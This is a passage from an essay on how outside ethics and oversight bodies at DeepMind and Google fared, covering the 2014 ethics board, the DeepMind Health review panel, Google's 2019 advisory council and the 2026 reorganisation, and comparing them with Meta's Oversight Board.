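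The objections continued in October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over its military work. She resigned because of the company's existing contracts rather than speculation about an AI apocalypse, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Turner and Liguori each gave up a job at one of the world's leading laboratories, which is much more than an unpaid adviser gives up by resigning, but the agreement remained in place.

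### The reorganisation of 2026

Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced changes to DeepMind's leadership on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in a restructuring that followed delays to new models and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google described his new role as an expanded one, focused on science and long-term strategy.

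Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of the laboratory's work on Gemini, promised that the laboratory's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he also said he wanted it to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He works in California, about 6,000 miles from the London office, and did not take over the title of chief executive. Three anonymous engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory, which was losing some of its independence. One of them called the change a "small step" in a longer trend.

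Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Some of its subjects overlapped with the 2017 unit's, and Weidinger's survey had already discussed what happens when people trust a chatbot too much. But there is no record that the team grew out of the unit, and most of its testing concerned dangers that the unit's public projects had barely covered.

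Members of the team feared that their research would become less independent. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to spot threats or even to ask the right questions. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's reporting. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on its models and products. Quartz reported that Helen King, the head of the team, replied that its access, staffing and publication would continue.

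King's assurances address the fears about access and publishing, but not the change of management. Outsiders can check at least the assurance about publishing by watching what the team publishes. A researcher who finds that a chatbot harms its users will now report within the organisation whose job includes persuading governments not to regulate Google too heavily. This can matter even if managers suppress nothing, because they can influence which studies get staff and time. Google's two explanations are also hard to reconcile. It said it moved responsibility researchers into DeepMind in 2024 to be near the models, then moved a responsibility team out again in 2026 to be near other responsibility teams.

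On 16 September, within weeks of that move, researchers from Google and DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes it as a forum for the two companies' staff and outside researchers, meant to make complex academic work accessible to the public. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The plan has much in common with the 2017 unit's, and some of the same people are involved. Stephen Cave, who led the Leverhulme Centre when it became one of the unit's partners, contributed an essay on utopianism. Another essay assesses eleven policies for managing economic disruption, a subject on which the unit had produced little.

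Manyika wrote the introduction with Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders. The DeepMind Institute publishes its essays with a notice that they reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". The notice gives the writers some room to disagree with Google and leaves the company free to ignore them.

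## How other outside ethics bodies at DeepMind and Google fared

The fellows left too little evidence to show whether more power, money or openness would have given them influence. Google and DeepMind set up three other ethics bodies between 2014 and 2019, and each had something on paper that the fellows lacked. The AI ethics board had legal power, the review panel for DeepMind's health business had access and a budget, and Google's 2019 advisory council had scheduled meetings and a plan to publish.

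### The AI ethics board

In the year before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019). A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave the board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence, whenever DeepMind created it. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, described the terms of the sale more broadly in an interview, Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety*. He said Google accepted that nobody would use the technology for military purposes and that an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee it.

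In 2014 the board had power over artificial general intelligence, which did not exist. Suleyman confirmed in 2017 that this was the board's concern, and Quartz described it as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. On that description, the board's remit did not cover hospital records.

The companies never published the board's membership. A second source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on it, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions. A board that included the founders might protect DeepMind from Google, but it would be a much weaker check on DeepMind itself. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a DeepMind safety council whose only meeting took place at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. This was probably the same board, although Hodson's source said it still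 existed in 2019. Musk had by then co-founded a rival laboratory, OpenAI, so his side's account is not neutral.

### The autonomy talks

DeepMind's founders also wanted a lasting separation from Google. Mallaby says that between 2016 and 2019 Hassabis fought a secret campaign, called Project Mario, to press Google's leaders to accept an independent safety board. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal, who broke the story of the talks in May 2021, reported that they ended later, in April 2021.

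*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises Olson's findings that DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Neither made financial sense to Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Hodson put the 2017 loss alone at £282 million. Olson's later book, *Supremacy* (2024), describes the founders' hope of turning DeepMind into a "global interest company" run for the public good.

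Hassabis told employees on a video call that the talks had failed, and that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identified this body as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. It is unclear whether Google dissolved the 2014 board or let it lapse, but Google's leadership ended up largely controlling oversight that was supposed to be separate from it. The reported condition on military use did not hold either, since Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026.

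The founders could not secure an independent board even with a contract, a great deal of good publicity, and a loyal staff whom Google badly wanted to keep, so six unpaid advisers had little chance of securing one.

### The review panel for DeepMind Health

DeepMind announced a panel of nine outside reviewers in February 2016, together with DeepMind Health, the division responsible for Streams. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. DeepMind announced the panel two months before *New Scientist* set off the controversy over the Royal Free project, although Research Professional News described it as a response to concerns about the project. The hospital had already sent the patient records in October and November 2015, so the reviewers were appointed too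 late to object.

Suleyman chose the reviewers himself and wanted people who would "yell at us". They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could talk to the press freely. DeepMind asked only that they publish an annual report. It gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they spent £59,315 in the first year (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). The panel at first knew of no other company with such an arrangement, but a year later it had found one, the Guardian Council of the identity-checking company Yoti.

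The reviewers used the money well. They hired lawyers, who read DeepMind's unredacted contracts, and a security firm, which inspected the data centre and software. The firm found 11 weaknesses, one of medium severity and the rest low. Usability specialists found that clinicians could not work the app's screen in surgical gloves.

In its first report, the panel criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear, although DeepMind had already replaced it. The panel also thought DeepMind had not fully understood the complexity of the problems it was taking on, and had done too little to reassure the public about its links with Google. On the central question of the patient records, the panel's lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only on the hospital's instructions, and the panel left the matter to the hospital. medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, complained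 that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that its reviewers "seem happy with that".

That criticism is partly fair. The regulator took the same view of DeepMind's legal role, but an ethics panel could have asked about more than legal liability. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* found that the reviewers, despite their wide access, were unsure how DeepMind applied AI to medical records. But in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's access, budget and freedom to speak, and urged other companies handling sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

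DeepMind acted on some of the panel's advice. Streams had a button labelled "Will you see this person", which accepted only yes or no. The panel's specialists recommended developing it, and by the second report DeepMind had replaced it with a choice of three responses. DeepMind also published its new hospital contracts and hired a manager to oversee its use of data. In August 2017, a month after the first report, it began a programme of interviews, workshops and focus groups with patients, the public and health workers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) thought public engagement had changed more than any other part of the business. The regulator's ruling came out in the same week as the panel's first report, so DeepMind might have made some of these changes anyway, though it seems less likely that it would have changed the button without the panel's advice.

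In their second report, the reviewers made a more demanding recommendation, that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments binding on future owners and managers. They wanted to know how DeepMind Health would make money, and whether its promises would survive a new boss or an order from Alphabet ("Could this all be ended?"). They also noticed that DeepMind Health's website promised never to connect patient data to Google's accounts or services, while its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud.

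King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, promised to share ideas about the business model later and pointed out that DeepMind's contracts left hospitals in control of the data. He did not mention separation from Alphabet. Five months later, on 13 November, he, Hassabis and Suleyman announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. According to documents Hodson cites, DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice.

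DeepMind then disbanded the panel. It said the reviewers were too focused on the UK to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. That is a reason to appoint a broader panel, but there is no record that Google did so.

Mike Bracken, one of the reviewers, had quit long before, in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the panel was more radical than Bracken gave it credit for, because its reviewers were free to speak, while company directors owe a duty of confidentiality.

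By June 2018, even that freedom had begun to shrink. The panel agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report, and accepted that DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. Each reviewer would also receive £6,157 a year, which the panel had asked for because the work had become too heavy for volunteers.

### Google's advisory council

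On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs organisation, announced the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council would advise Google on difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker planned four meetings in 2019 and a published summary of the discussions. His organisation took over DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026.

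The eight members were the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the AI researchers Joanna Bryson and De Kai, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company working on automation in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Google's employees objected above all to James, because of her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. Johnson and Lichfield (2019) reported in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition for her removal. Gibbens's appointment was also controversial, coming less than a year after staff had protested against Google's drone work for the Pentagon. Acquisti withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google cancelled it, saying it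 "can't function as we wanted".

One argument for including James was that a company whose products serve people of every political opinion may want a conservative among its advisers, and Google had said it was looking for diverse perspectives. Staff could answer that someone who opposed equal treatment for some of the people affected should not advise on fairness. Google avoided the argument by abolishing the council. Bryson (2019) highly valued advisers who would say exactly what they thought and change their minds when they learned something new. The council never met, so nobody found out whether its members could have done that.

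Google would have learned of the objections sooner if it had consulted its staff before choosing the members. But employees could object only because Google had published the names, and the secret board of 2014 never faced a petition.

### The four bodies compared

| Body | Named members | Access to projects | Published findings | Binding power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fellows (2017) | Six | Unknown | None known | None known | Unrecorded |
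| AI ethics board (2014) | None officially | Unknown | None | Reportedly, over future artificial general intelligence | Unclear; mostly Google executives reviewed DeepMind's work from 2021 |
| DeepMind Health panel (2016) | Nine | Broad, including unredacted contracts | Two annual reports | None | DeepMind wound it up after Google took over the health work |
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Eight | None; it never met | None | None | Google cancelled it after nine days |

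The health panel is the only one of the four that demonstrably changed anything, even though it had no binding power. It had a product to examine, its own budget, and permission to publish what it found. This suggests that the fellows could have achieved more on the same terms, even as pure advisers. But DeepMind gave up little by making the changes. When the panel asked for a commitment that would have bound Alphabet, it did not get one, as critics of advisory bodies would have predicted.

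The panel did good work, but DeepMind closed it because the business had moved. A body that belongs to one division of a company always runs this risk.

It is hard to conclude much more than that from only four cases. All four bodies answered to the same corporate family, and they had very different jobs. The health panel had access, money and a narrow subject, so comparing it with the others cannot separate the effect of its budget from that of its access. The ethics board may also have raised private objections that changed DeepMind's plans, but because it was secret, outsiders would not know.

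### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the obvious comparison for these four because it has used its binding power. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse but must answer publicly.

In April 2025 Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's original decisions to leave up three Facebook posts supporting the previous summer's anti-immigrant riots in Britain, because it judged that the posts risked imminent harm. The ruling covered only three posts and came months after the riots, but no outside adviser at DeepMind or Google is known to have overruled either company.

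Meta has sometimes acted on the board's recommendations too. In 2024 the board called Meta's rules on manipulated media incoherent, in a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. Meta responded by labelling a much wider range of AI-generated content.

The limits of the board's power became clear in January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing an assessment of the effect on human rights. It could order Meta to remove a post, but it could only recommend that Meta study the consequences of the rule changes.
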